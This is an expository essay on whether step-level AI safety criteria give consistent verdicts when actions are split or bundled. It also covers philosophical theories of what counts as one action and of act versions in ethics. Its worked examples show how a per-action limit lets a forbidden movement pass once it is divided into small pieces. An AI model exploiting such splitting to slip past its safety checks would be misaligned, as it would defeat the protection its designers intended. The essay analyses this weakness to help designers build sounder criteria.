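# Whether per-action AI safety criteria hold when actions are split or bundled

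## Per-action safety criteria and the ways an action space can change

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot clearing a table, a program driving a car or a language model working through a folder of files. Many proposals for keeping such agents safe use step-level criteria, which are penalties, limits or checks that apply to each action separately rather than to the whole course of behaviour. Some subtract points for each side effect, while others cap the risk of each action or run a check before each step.

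The designer, however, chooses what counts as one action. A designer can give the robot a single action, "clear the table", or several thousand small joint movements, and the cups may end up in the same place by the same route. Splitting means describing one action as several smaller ones, and bundling means describing several actions as one larger one. If a criterion forbids the large action but allows all of its parts, the protection it offers depends on how the designer listed the actions. Philosophers have long disputed what makes something one act rather than several, but an engineer has to settle the matter in practice before the agent can run.

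### Agents, states and rewards

The usual mathematical description comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards. Its basic model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the current state *s* of its environment and picks an action *a* from the action space, the set of actions available in that state. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of moving to each new state depends only on *s* and *a*, not on earlier history.

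A policy, written π, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the value. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest value.

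The model does not specify how long a step lasts or how much an action contains. A primitive action is one that the chosen description does not divide further. For a robot, it might be a brief torque at one joint.

### Three forms of step-level criterion

Safety researchers usually add a second number to this model, a cost, and restrict the policies that the agent may use. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways to write the restriction. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses three: a cap on total cost, a ban on certain states, and a limit at every time step. This section uses the same three groups and puts penalties with caps on totals, because both add up a number computed for each step.

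Side-effect penalties are the simplest case of a safety criterion that adds up across actions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the general form as the designer's reward minus λ·d, where d measures how far the actual state departs from a baseline and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline is the state that would have resulted from some safe default, often doing nothing (the no-op). The penalty applies at every step and accumulates along with the agent's rewards. A cap on the total penalty uses the same sum but compares it with a fixed limit.

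A per-step limit, by contrast, requires the cost of every single action to stay below a threshold, regardless of what came before. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends caps on the total for quantities such as energy consumption, and per-step limits for avoiding accidents and damage. That is sensible as far as it goes, since acting carefully at other times does not undo a collision.

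The remaining form is a check on the state the agent reaches. The designer marks some states as unsafe, and the agent must avoid them or enter them only rarely. If the designer counts unsafe steps, the total depends on the length of a step. A robot that stands in a hazardous area for two seconds takes two unsafe steps if each step lasts one second and four if each lasts half a second, though its behavior is the same. The probability of ever entering the area does not increase with this repeated counting.

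*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two quantities with a cost that depends explicitly on the number of steps. Over the T+1 steps of a run, each unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe state has a cost of −δ/(T+1). Without discounting, keeping the expected total cost at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ, and hence also the chance of any unsafe step. If a designer doubles the number of steps but forgets to change the constant δ/(T+1), the limit becomes 2δ.

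### Options: one choice in place of many

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave bundling the mathematical form that researchers still use, the option. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start it;
- a policy, which selects the primitive actions while the option runs;
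- a termination condition β(s), the probability that the option ends on reaching state *s*.

One of the examples from 1999 is an option for opening a door. The agent can start the option only where there is a door. It then follows a policy of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. After each primitive action, the option either stops, with probability β, or continues with the next primitive action chosen by the policy. Because the policy depends on the current state, an option is more flexible than a fixed script. A primitive action is an option that lasts one step.

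The part of the agent that selects among options treats the whole sequence as one choice. It needs to predict only where the option will end and how much reward will arrive on the way. If the option lasts *k* steps, that reward is r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ, and all later reward is multiplied by γᵏ. Discounting therefore continues at each step within the option. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third of three steps counts for 0.81 at the start, whether the agent chose three times or once. If the designer had treated the option as a single time step, the same reward would have counted in full, and bundling alone would have made the behaviour look better.

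Sutton and colleagues prove that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can take different lengths of time. Each policy over options also determines a "flat" policy over primitive actions, so the same behaviour can be formally described in terms of either options or primitive actions.

Their example is a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The primitive actions move the agent one cell up, down, left or right and succeed two times in three. There are also eight options, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's hallways. When the goal was a hallway, two rounds of planning with the options gave every cell an accurate value, while two rounds with primitive actions reached only the cells near the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent could not solve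 the task without its primitive actions. Adding options to the primitive actions never changes the best achievable value, but replacing the primitive actions with options can lower it.

Safety checks need similar care when a designer moves them from actions to options. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses the motivating example of accelerating towards a green light, which may be safe at that moment but leave too little room to stop when the light turns red. In this literature, a shield is a component that blocks unsafe actions or makes the agent less likely to choose them. The paper's shield starts from a probability that each primitive action is safe and defines an option's safety as the expected product of those probabilities along its course. A one-step option therefore has the same safety value as its action. Three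 steps that are each 90% safe make an option that is about 73% safe, provided the hazards at each step are independent given the path.

The product of the steps' safety probabilities is the same however the designer groups the steps. But if the primitive actions themselves are split, the new parts need their own probabilities. If a designer splits a 90% safe action into two equal halves, each half should be about 95% safe; assigning 90% to both would make the pair only 81% safe. In a simulated city where each option drove the agent to the next intersection, Ascari and colleagues found that their shield, learned during training, cut violations on the larger map by 87% compared with an agent that chose among the same options without a shield.

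### Four ways to change an action space

In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) surveyed agents built for video games and found that designers routinely alter action spaces, mostly by intuition. In the Minecraft competition MineRL, the first-placed team gave its agent 10 actions and the second-placed team gave its agent 216. Four kinds of change matter for safety criteria, and they raise different problems.

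**Grouping in time** is splitting and bundling in the strict sense, and it is formalized using options. It changes how many times a criterion applies to the same stretch of behaviour. On the forum LessWrong, TurnTrout acknowledged that finer actions could arbitrarily increase an early version of the attainable utility penalty, which an agent incurs for changing its ability to reach other goals.

**Duplicating** an action means listing it under several labels. This gives the agent no new ability, so it doesn't affect a criterion that measures physical effects. It causes problems for a criterion that depends on how the agent spreads its choices across labels. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) gives an example with three actions, two of which lead to the same state. An agent with an incentive to choose evenly among the labels will enter that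 state two times in three, even though only two states are reachable.

The distortion can grow without bound. In *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) describe a choice between a path that ends at once and one that leads to a state with *n* equally rewarded actions. An agent trained with the common bonus for varied choices takes the short path with probability 1/(n+1), which is 10% when *n* is 9 and 1% when *n* is 99. Their remedy divides the bonus in each state by its largest possible value there, which keeps the probability at one third for any *n* above one.

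Duplicate actions can also affect learning in unplanned ways. The Atari game *Enduro* needs nine actions, and the full Atari set of 18 adds only duplicates. Yet in tests by Kanervisto and colleagues, agents with the full set outperformed agents with the nine.

**Merging** puts different actions under one label. It often happens when a designer sorts a continuous quantity, such as the speed of a camera turn, into a few bins. (If the designer then keeps only one speed per bin, the other speeds are no longer available, which is removal.) Suppose the label "nudge" covers pushes of 5 cm and 15 cm, each equally likely, and the rule allows pushes of up to 10 cm. The average push is 10 cm, which meets the limit, but half of the pushes exceed it. Wachi and colleagues separate constraints on the expected cost from constraints that must hold with probability one, and a merged label can satisfy the first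 kind while violating the second.

**Removing** actions reduces what the agent can do, rather than only changing how its actions are described. In Minecraft, designers often remove "sneak" and "backward", and some keep "attack" permanently on. An agent that always attacks has no true no-op, so a penalty that compares each action with doing nothing no longer has a baseline. Whether a remaining action counts as safe can then change, even though the action itself is the same.

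### The consistency test and a worked example

The test for a criterion is whether it gives the same physical behaviour the same verdict under two descriptions. Mohammadpour and colleagues make a closely related demand of learning methods, that changing a robot's unit of acceleration from metres to feet should not change its optimal policy. When actions are split or bundled, the comparison has to hold the behaviour fixed, including its speed and its effects at every moment. An agent that decides afresh at each step may abandon a plan halfway, where an agent committed to an option would finish it. The test does not cover such cases, because the behaviour itself differs. A criterion can also pass the test without being good, since a rule that forbids everything passes.

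Suppose a robot may push a vase at most 10 cm per action. This rule forbids a 30 cm push as one action but allows it if the designer describes it as three 10 cm actions. In a second case, the robot pushes the vase 15 cm out and 15 cm back. The table compares the per-action limit with two running totals and a check that the vase is within 12 cm of its starting point at the end of every action.

| Criterion | 30 cm push, one action | 30 cm push, three actions | Out and back, one action | Out and back, two actions |
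|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 cm of pushing per action | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Distance pushed, summed | 30 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Net displacement per action, summed | 30 cm | 30 cm | 0 cm | 30 cm |
| Vase within 12 cm after each action | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

Only the summed distance stays the same however a movement is divided into actions, because the length of two movements joined together equals the sum of their lengths. Splitting an action can raise the summed net displacement but never lower it, because movements in opposite directions cancel within a bundled action but not across separate ones. The per-action limit errs in the opposite direction, because splitting makes a movement easier to pass. A three-metre push would pass as 30 actions, and a push of any length would pass if the pieces were small enough.

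A per-action limit may be a proxy for something else. If every action lasts one second, 10 cm per action is a speed limit, and moving the vase 30 cm in one second really is different from moving it 30 cm in three. The designer could then write the rule as 10 cm per second, which gives the same result for a three-second push at constant speed however many actions it contains. A speed limit does not help if the concern is the total distance the vase travels.

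A running allowance limits the total whether an action is taken whole or split into smaller ones. Wachi and colleagues show that capping total cost is equivalent to limiting each step to whatever remains of the budget. If a robot may push a vase 25 cm in total, its remaining allowance before each of three 10 cm pushes is 25, 15 and 5 cm, so the third push is forbidden, just as a single 30 cm push would be. The equivalence requires that costs are never negative, because otherwise a later negative cost could bring the total back within budget after the robot had exceeded it. The rule forbids the full 30 cm in both cases, but with the smaller pushes, the vase has already moved 20 cm by the time the rule stops the robot.

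## What counts as one action

A designer who divides a push of the vase into three actions has to decide where one action ends and the next begins. Philosophers have mostly debated how to count actions in cases where everything the agent does happens at once. For example, a man moves his finger, which flips a switch, which turns on a light, which alerts a burglar. Philosophers disagree about whether he performed four actions or one action that can be described in four ways. Anyone who writes a rule that applies to each action needs to either settle this question or write the rule so that it doesn't depend on the answer.

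### One movement under several descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe started the modern debate in 1957 with the example of a man who moves his arm, operates a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. Ulatowski's *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?* (2008) recounts her answer that he performs one action with four descriptions, each of which depends on wider circumstances than the one before.

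Donald Davidson defended the same answer with the case of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) argues that moving her hand and killing the king were one action. If they were two, and one caused the other, the queen would have caused herself to kill the king, and we could ask how she did that. According to Davidson, the only available answer is that she moved her hand. But that movement was already enough to cause the death, so she had nothing further to do. For Davidson, all that people ever do is move their bodies, and "the rest is up to nature". To kill someone is to do something that causes a death, and what the queen did was move her hand.

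On this view, a description can stretch to include more and more consequences while the action stays the same. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect. For Davidson, an event is an action only if it is intentional under at least one description, so the effect applies only where there is some intention. If a naval officer presses a button to order tea and the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, he sank the *Bismarck*, because he meant to press the button. He did not sink it if a wave threw him against the button.

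The main objection uses Leibniz's law, the principle that if "two" things are one, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Alvin Goldman collected cases that seem to break it. His *Action and Crime* (1994) describes Ned, whose piano playing sends Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. Ned's playing woke Molly, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly. Similarly, in the burglar case, the man alerted the burglar by turning on the light, but he did not turn on the light by alerting the burglar. If the two acts were identical, he should have done each by doing the other.

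Defenders of the one-action view can reply that the odd sentences are true and only sound wrong. The legal philosopher Michael Moore agrees, and says they sound wrong because they repeat information. As Goldman points out, that doesn't explain the piano case, where nothing is repeated. Norvin Richards has a better reply to the argument from "by". Gerald Ford was the most powerful American by virtue of being President, and not the other way round, yet the President and the most powerful American were the same man. Goldman answers that being President and being the most powerful American are two different states of affairs. This answer works only if acts are more like states of affairs than like people, which is the point in dispute.

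### A separate act for each property

Goldman himself holds that an act consists in an agent exemplifying a property at a time. Acts are identical only if they share the same agent, property and time. Flipping a switch and alerting a burglar are different properties, since people often do one without the other, so the man performs at least four acts. Even saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly are distinct acts. If John answers the phone just after a quarrel, his tension explains why he speaks loudly but not why he says "hello", since he would have said it anyway.

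Goldman then has to explain why these acts belong together, and he does so with a relation that he calls generation. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), set out its four kinds:

- causal, as when flipping a switch causes a light to come on and so generates the act of turning it on;
- conventional, as when moving a chess piece generates checkmate under the rules of the game;
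- simple, as when jumping 18 feet generates outjumping a rival who managed 15;
- augmentation, as when going for a run generates going for a run at a certain speed.

The acts form a tree with the bodily movement at its root. Ned's hand movements generate his piano playing, which generates both his sending Dolly to sleep and his waking Molly.

Critics complain that the tree has no limit, because every further detail of time, place or manner adds an act. In Moore's example, a man who kisses a woman tenderly on the cheek seems, on this theory, to have kissed her several times. Goldman replies that there is only one act of the type "kissing", along with one of the type "kissing tenderly" and one of the type "kissing on the cheek". This avoids the extra kisses, but it makes a total number of acts of little use until someone decides which type to count. McCann (1983), in *Individuating Actions*,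 proposes to keep both the single coarse action and the many fine ones, rather than make either the only correct unit.

### Larger acts and the time of a killing

Irving Thalberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson took a position between these two. They held that alerting the burglar is a larger act that includes the finger movement and some of its effects. Ulatowski illustrates Thalberg's version with a prime minister who presses a button, launching missiles two hours later that strike their targets two hours after that. The prime minister's decision, the events in his brain and the movement of his finger make up the small act. The large act also includes the launch and the strikes, so he accomplishes more than a finger movement without doing anything extra. This view explains how the acts can be closely related without being identical, and it does not count a new act for every adverb added to a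 description. Thomson, for instance, distinguishes a killing from a shooting but identifies the killing with the killing by shooting.

But such acts seem to last too long. If lightning kills the prime minister on a golf course before the missiles land, he would still be destroying cities after his death. Ulatowski adds that a putt he made in the meantime would become part of the attack, but that does not follow, because the putt causes none of the destruction.

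The one-action view has the opposite problem. Suppose Smith shoots Jones on Tuesday and Jones dies on Wednesday. If the killing is identical to the movement of Smith's finger, the killing is over on Tuesday, while Jones is still alive. Moore accepts this and says that the movement gains the property of having caused a death only when the death occurs. In the same way, a gunshot becomes the first shot of a war only if a war follows. Davidson found the puzzle hard enough that he replaced his first solution in 1985.

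Goldman's theory allows the killing to last until Wednesday, or to happen at the same time as the finger movement without being identical to it. Goldman also suggests that an act may have a primary location, where the agent is, and a secondary one, where the victim is. Courts date the killing from the bodily movement when deciding whether the killer had the required intent at the time, but they start the time limit for prosecution at the death.

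Fine (2022), in *Acts and Embodiment*, gives the most satisfying treatment of the timing, agreeing with Goldman that the shooting and the killing are distinct but placing both on Tuesday. Fine builds an act from a basis and a description. Smith's shooting, together with the description "being a killing", forms a new object, the killing, which takes its time and place from the shooting. Jones's death comes in only through the description, so it does not extend the act. The account also explains why the same shot could have missed, but the same killing could not have left Jones alive. It requires accepting a great many objects that are partly made of descriptions, and Fine concedes that working out which of them an ordinary phrase refers to is a large and difficult task.

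### Dividing behaviour in time

None of this settles how to divide a long stretch of behaviour. Ulatowski quotes an example from Goldman that separates the two problems, in which a man drives a nail into a wall with four blows of a hammer.

| What the description covers | Each blow | All four blows |
|---|---|---|
| The body | swings his hand | swings his hand four times |
| The tool | swings the hammer | swings the hammer four times |
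| The result | drives the nail a little way in | drives the nail into the wall |

The acts in a column are described differently but cover the same stretch of time, and each generates the one below it. Acts across a row cover different lengths of time. For Goldman, no single blow generates any of the acts in the last column. The four swings together make up the longer swinging, which generates the rest of its column. The dispute about the burglar and duplicate labels in an action space both involve differences within a column, while splitting and bundling involve differences across a row.

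Baking a cake is an extended action that includes weighing the flour, beating the eggs and lighting the oven. These are actions in their own right, and they happen at different times, so they cannot be one movement under several descriptions. Davidson treats loading and aiming a gun as actions that prepare for hitting the target, which the shooter then does by moving a finger. On that account, a baker would bake the cake simply by putting the tin in the oven, and everything earlier would be preparation. That leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by baking a cake.

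Fine's account is more useful here because it allows acts to combine into compounds and distinguishes a compound from an activity. A stroll consists of steps, but it could still have been the same stroll if it had been shorter or followed another route, whereas the compound of exactly those steps could not have varied in this way. Baking also seems to be an activity, since it could have been the same baking if the cook had beaten the eggs for another minute.

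We still need a reason to group these steps together and not others. The philosopher Carl Ginet also holds that a whole act can consist of several smaller acts, as dialling a telephone number consists of dialling its digits. Ulatowski objects that the theory could also combine cooking dinner on Monday with attending a conference two weeks later, though neither is a means to the other and they serve no common end. Requiring a shared plan would rule out this combination, but the boundaries of an action would then depend on what the agent is planning, which an observer may not know. Baking the cake may also itself be one step in a plan for a birthday party.

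### What a rule applies to

Suppose a program with the rule "delete nothing" saves a new report under the same name as an old one. The single save command stores the new report and destroys the old one.

If there is only one action here, it can be described as both saving and deleting, so the designer must specify which descriptions matter. If every true description matters, the rule forbids the command, but it also forbids any command that destroys a file through an unforeseeable chain of events. If only intended descriptions matter, a program that intended only to save its report has kept the rule, and Davidson's officer could be excused for sinking the *Bismarck* on the same grounds.

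On Goldman's theory, the saving follows the rule and the deleting breaks it, even though the program issues only one command. The program cannot issue half a command, so the designer needs a further principle, such as blocking any command that generates at least one forbidden act. A similar problem arises in criminal law. A driver who is drunk, speeding and on the wrong side of the road commits three offences in one stretch of driving. Yet courts do not want to punish a single punch as both battery and aggravated battery, so they also need a larger unit of action. Goldman defines one by grouping all the acts that a single basic act generates.

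The theories also give different totals. When one shot kills two people, Davidson counts one action and Goldman counts two killings. Under a limit of one deletion per action, a command that erases a folder of 40 files would pass if the designer counted as Davidson does, and fail if the designer counted deletions the way Goldman counts killings. Moore avoids the problem by counting one action but a separate wrong for each victim. A designer can do the same by limiting the number of files lost rather than the number of deleting actions.

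If larger acts have smaller ones as parts, the designer must choose the level at which the rule applies. For example, a program might move a file to a bin that the system empties after 30 days. A rule about the command can be applied immediately, but a rule about the whole act, including the erasure, may be impossible to apply until the file is beyond recovery. The designer would also have to decide whether a permitted act can have a forbidden part.

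### The search for a smallest unit

Basic actions seem to be the best candidates for a unit that does not depend on the designer's convenience. A basic action is one that an agent performs without using another action to do it. According to the Notre Dame notes, Goldman starts from types of act that an agent can typically perform at will, without any specific knowledge of how to bring them about. An instance of such a type is basic if it is intentional and no other intentional act of these types generates it. Raising an arm is usually basic, unless the agent lifts it with the other arm.

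What counts as a basic action depends on the agent's skills. A practised pianist can play a chord as one basic action, while a beginner has to find three keys. If a designer set limits per basic action, an agent that learned a new skill would change what counted as one action for it, and could change what the limits allowed.

Davidson's bodily movements are no firmer as a unit of action. He argues that whether an action is primitive depends on how we describe it, so "primitive" does not pick out a class of actions. The man's finger movement is primitive when described as moving a finger, but not when described as alerting a burglar. Other candidates come earlier in the causal chain, such as muscle contractions, brain activity or an act of trying. The 2012 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reports that it has been hard to argue for one choice without assuming what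 the other side denies. Fine is inclined to treat trying as the core of an act, but a single attempt can last a second or an afternoon.

Ordinary usage does not settle how to count actions either. In an experiment, Ulatowski found that people's judgements about this seemed to depend on whether the consequences were good or bad. Ginet thinks the dispute is largely verbal and that nothing else in the philosophy of action depends on it.

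These theories do not single out a smallest unit of action, but Goldman's tree helps when the same action can be described in several ways. A designer can treat a command and everything it generates as one item, so that relabelling the command does not change whether it passes. The tree does not settle how to divide actions over time. Each hammer blow is the root of its own tree, and the four blows together are the root of another, so a per-tree limit can pass each blow but fail the four together, as the 10 cm limit did with the vase.

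## Whether moral verdicts on an act agree with verdicts on its parts

The hammer problem takes another form in moral philosophy, where a theory can imply that an act is right but that part of it is wrong. Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a difficulty for act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative would have a better outcome. To apply that view, a person first has to list the alternatives, and the verdict can depend on how specifically they describe them.

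### The problem of act versions

In the 1960s, Lars Bergström and Hector-Neri Castañeda found a difficulty in judging an act and its parts by the same moral criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates Castañeda's argument with a teacher who does the most good by opening the window and shutting the door. If he ought to do both, he presumably ought to do each. But if people ought to do only what produces more good than any alternative, each act must be better than the other, which is impossible. Bergström answered that two acts are alternatives only if the agent cannot do both, so opening the window and shutting the door are not alternatives.

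That solves the problem of the window, but a harder one remains for acts that are versions of other acts. For instance, baking a pumpkin pie is a more specific version of baking a pie. The outcome of the less specific act is whatever would happen if the agent did it, so it depends on which version the agent would choose.

In *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, Portmore (2016) describes a doctor, Singh, who can inject a patient with drug A, drug B, both at once or neither. Both together would cure his painful condition, either alone would kill him, and with neither he would be in pain for the rest of his life. Singh has a grudge and is going to give him just one drug. If she gave him either drug, she would withhold the other. Nothing prevents her from giving both, and if she decided to cure him, she would succeed. Suppose that the cure, lifelong pain and death have values of 10,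 0 and −100, and that an act is permissible if and only if no available act has a better outcome.

| Act | What would happen | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give both drugs | The patient recovers | 10 | permissible |
| Give A | Singh withholds B and the patient dies | −100 | impermissible |
| Give B | Singh withholds A and the patient dies | −100 | impermissible |
| Give neither | The patient stays in pain | 0 | impermissible |

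Singh therefore ought to give both drugs, even though the same criterion forbids her to give A and forbids her to give B. This is the opposite of what happened with the 10 cm limit on pushing the vase, which allowed each part of a movement but forbade the whole.

### Permissibility and what an act involves

Most people would reason that if Singh may give both drugs, she may give A. Campbell Brown's *Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2017) describes the principle behind this reasoning as closure under implication: any act that a permissible act implies must itself be permissible. One act implies another when the agent cannot do it without also doing the other. Applied to Singh, the principle leads to a contradiction:

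1. Giving both drugs has the best available outcome, so it is permissible.
2. Singh cannot give both drugs without giving A, so by closure, giving A is permissible.
3. Giving A would have an outcome of −100, and she has better acts available, so giving A is impermissible.

Steps 1 and 3 apply the same rule about outcomes, and they conflict only because step 2 assumes closure, the principle that if an act is permissible, so is everything it involves. But an act can have the best outcome even when something it involves does not. Giving A does not have the best outcome, because if Singh gave A, she would not go on to complete the cure. Anyone who accepts the case has to give up either closure or the claim that the permissible acts are exactly those with the best outcomes.

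Portmore defends closure by arguing that ordinary practical reasoning relies on it. People conclude that if they are permitted to do something, they are also permitted to take the steps it requires. The principle is also weaker than it might sound. It permits Singh to give A, but not to give A without B, since giving both drugs does not involve giving A alone.

Non-utilitarian theories also face this problem. Portmore restricts the argument to cases in which the act with the best outcome is also best in every other moral respect, such as keeping promises and respecting the patient's wishes. In those cases, it is hard to see how any plausible theory could permit an act with a worse outcome. Requiring only a good enough outcome does not help, because killing the patient is not good enough either.

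### Judging every act or only the most specific ones

Omnists apply the same test directly to every act, however general or specific. Portmore argues that nearly all existing moral theories are omnist, including the usual versions of utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and egoism. An omnist can avoid the contradiction by rejecting closure, as Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter did in 1986. They held that a person can have a duty to do two things together without having a duty to do each. Jackson later accepted the inference for acts done at the same time, so that a duty to raise both arms includes a duty to raise the left one. His later view would seem to apply to Singh's two injections.

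Maximalists keep closure but apply the test only to maximal acts, which are so specific that no further detail would make a moral difference. Any less specific act is permissible if a permissible maximal act involves it. Singh's best maximal act might be to give both drugs, in the right doses, with sterile needles. Giving A is part of that act and so is permissible, even though the patient would die if Singh gave it. Holly Smith first formulated the view in 1978, and Bykvist (2002) developed a variant of it.

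Brown defends maximalism by studying how acts are related. Nair's *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism* explains that, on Brown's account, available acts combine the way sentences do with "and", "or" and "not". If giving A and giving B are acts, then so are giving both, giving at least one and not giving A. The acts are ordered by implication, and the maximal acts are the most specific ones an agent can perform.

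An omnist could copy the maximalist's verdicts by choosing a more complicated test, on which an act is permissible because some maximal act with the best outcome involves it. Portmore objects that this gives the wrong explanation for the maximal acts themselves. Giving both drugs properly is permissible because it is the best thing to do, and it seems irrelevant that a best maximal act involves it. The objection is fair, but it concerns only the explanation, since the two theories would permit and forbid exactly the same acts.

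Critics can make a similar complaint against maximalism. Brushing one's teeth at bedtime seems permissible simply because it prevents decay, whatever maximal act it belongs to. Portmore replies that the permission depends on there being an acceptable way to brush. If the only available brush had wire bristles, brushing would do more damage than not brushing and would no longer be permissible. Singh's case supports maximalism more strongly. Giving A would not have good consequences, so the reason she may give it must be that she may give both.

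### One intention or two

Johan Gustafsson raises a different objection to maximalism in *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions* (2014). Sometimes an agent can either intend two successive acts from the start or intend the first now and the second only when the time comes. The consequences may differ even though the acts are the same.

Portmore's version of the objection uses a game. A player decides whether to enter and later takes either a transparent box containing $1,000 or both that box and an opaque one. The opaque box contains $1 if the player already intended to take both boxes on entering, and $1,000,001 otherwise. The player learns this only after entering. Until then, as far as the player knows, the opaque box might contain a large debt. A player who enters intending to take both boxes leaves with $1,001. A player who enters without that intention and then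 takes both leaves with $1,001,001. If a maximal act consists only of things people do at will, both players have performed the same one, and a maximalist cannot require the more profitable course.

Gustafsson proposes judging combinations of acts instead. Each combination includes everything the agent does in the situation and excludes every other act, so acting on one intention and acting on two can count as different combinations. On this view, the agent should perform the best combination. Gustafsson adds that this view, unlike maximalism, respects normative invariance, the principle that an act's moral status does not depend on which acts the agent actually performs.

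Portmore responds by counting the formation of an intention as part of an option. Entering while already intending to take both boxes is then a different maximal option from entering without that intention, and the maximalist can require the better one. This repair is simpler, but people usually cannot form an intention merely by deciding to have it, so the theory requires things that they cannot do at will. Portmore accepts this, pointing out that people also seem to have duties to believe what their evidence supports and to want what is best for their children.

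### Professor Procrastinate

Singh's injections happen at the same moment, but when the parts of an act come one after another, a further question is how far people should take their own later conduct as given. In the standard example, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best outcome, worth 3, is that he accepts and writes the review. Declining is worth 2, and accepting without writing the review is worth 1. The professor can write it, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off.

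Actualists judge an act by what would happen if the agent did it. Accepting would lead to the outcome worth 1, so they conclude that the professor ought to decline. Possibilists ask whether an act is part of the best series of acts the agent could perform over the rest of his life. Accepting is part of that series, so they conclude that he ought to accept. The two sides may agree about what the professor is able to do and still disagree about whether his predictable failure affects what he ought to do.

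Possibilism avoids the clash in Singh's case. On this view, the value of giving A is the value of the best course that includes it, so giving A is worth 10, the same as giving both drugs. A part can never score lower than a whole that contains it, so closure holds.

Following the possibilist's instruction may bring about the worst outcome. Suppose the professor must decide whether to comment on a student's job talk, and the student will get no job offer if the professor agrees and then does nothing. According to possibilists, the professor still ought to agree. They reply that this is his unconditional duty, and that he may also have a conditional duty to decline, given that he will not do the work. A friend who knows the professor well should surely tell him to decline, but possibilists deny that good advice has to be true. Fred Feldman compares advising the professor to dealing with a child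 who always does the opposite of what adults say. If lives depend on the child turning right, adults should not tell the child to do so.

Actualism has the opposite fault of letting people escape duties through their own bad character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, in which case he will kill nobody tomorrow. He could easily kill nobody on either day, yet on standard versions of actualism he ought to kill one person today. This objection is serious because the killing looks like the lesser evil only in light of what he would freely do next.

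Holly Smith uses a driving example to show a difficulty that simultaneous acts raise for actualists. A driver is behind a slow truck in a tunnel. She is going to change lanes, which is illegal and will disrupt traffic, and she is not going to accelerate. Changing lanes causes less disruption if she accelerates, so, given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate. Given that she will not accelerate, she should stay in her lane. Each verdict depends on her not following the other, and if she follows both, she drives into the back of the truck, which is the worst of the four possible outcomes.

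Smith concluded that a theory should compare complete combinations of what the agent could do at a given moment, rather than hold fixed what the agent is freely doing then. The best combination here is to stay in lane without accelerating. Later authors developed this into securitism, on which the relevant options are the courses of action that an agent can secure by what they now intend. Portmore applies it to the professor. If resolving now to write the review would ensure that he writes it, he ought to accept and resolve to write it. If no present resolution would work, accepting and writing is no more an option for him now than controlling a future vote in Congress, and he ought to decline.

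Portmore's securitism seems the best treatment of the professor, because it makes his duty depend on something he can now control. But it still has an odd implication in a case from Jacob Ross, in which a woman's captors will corrupt her character. Nothing she intends today would ensure that she kills nobody in five years' time, and the best she can now ensure is that she kills only one person. Securitism therefore implies that her duty today is to kill just one person on that later date. When the day comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone, and that will be her duty instead.

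### Comparing an act with not doing it

*Binary act consequentialism* (Gustafsson 2024) defends minimalism, an older way of choosing an act's alternatives that Gustafsson attributes to Jeremy Bentham. A minimalist compares each voluntary act only with not doing it, and judges the act right if its outcome is no worse. Gustafsson combines minimalism with actualism because, on the usual form of possibilism, minimalists and maximalists prescribe the same conduct.

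Suppose the professor can now ensure that he writes the review by intending to write it. Accepting is worth 1 and not accepting is worth 2, so he ought to decline. Accepting and writing is worth 3, more than he would get otherwise, so he ought to do that too, but he cannot do both. Gustafsson answers that people can also avoid breaking a duty by acting so that the duty never arises. If the professor accepts and writes the review, it becomes true that he would write it if he accepted. Accepting is then worth 3, and he has no duty to decline.

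Under minimalism, no act in the best available combination of acts is wrong if the agent performs the whole combination. An act is wrong on the minimalist test only if leaving it undone would have led to a better outcome, and no better outcome was available. People can therefore use minimalism's verdicts as a guide by taking them all together. Gustafsson concedes that the moral status of a single act may depend on what else the agent does, which violates normative invariance.

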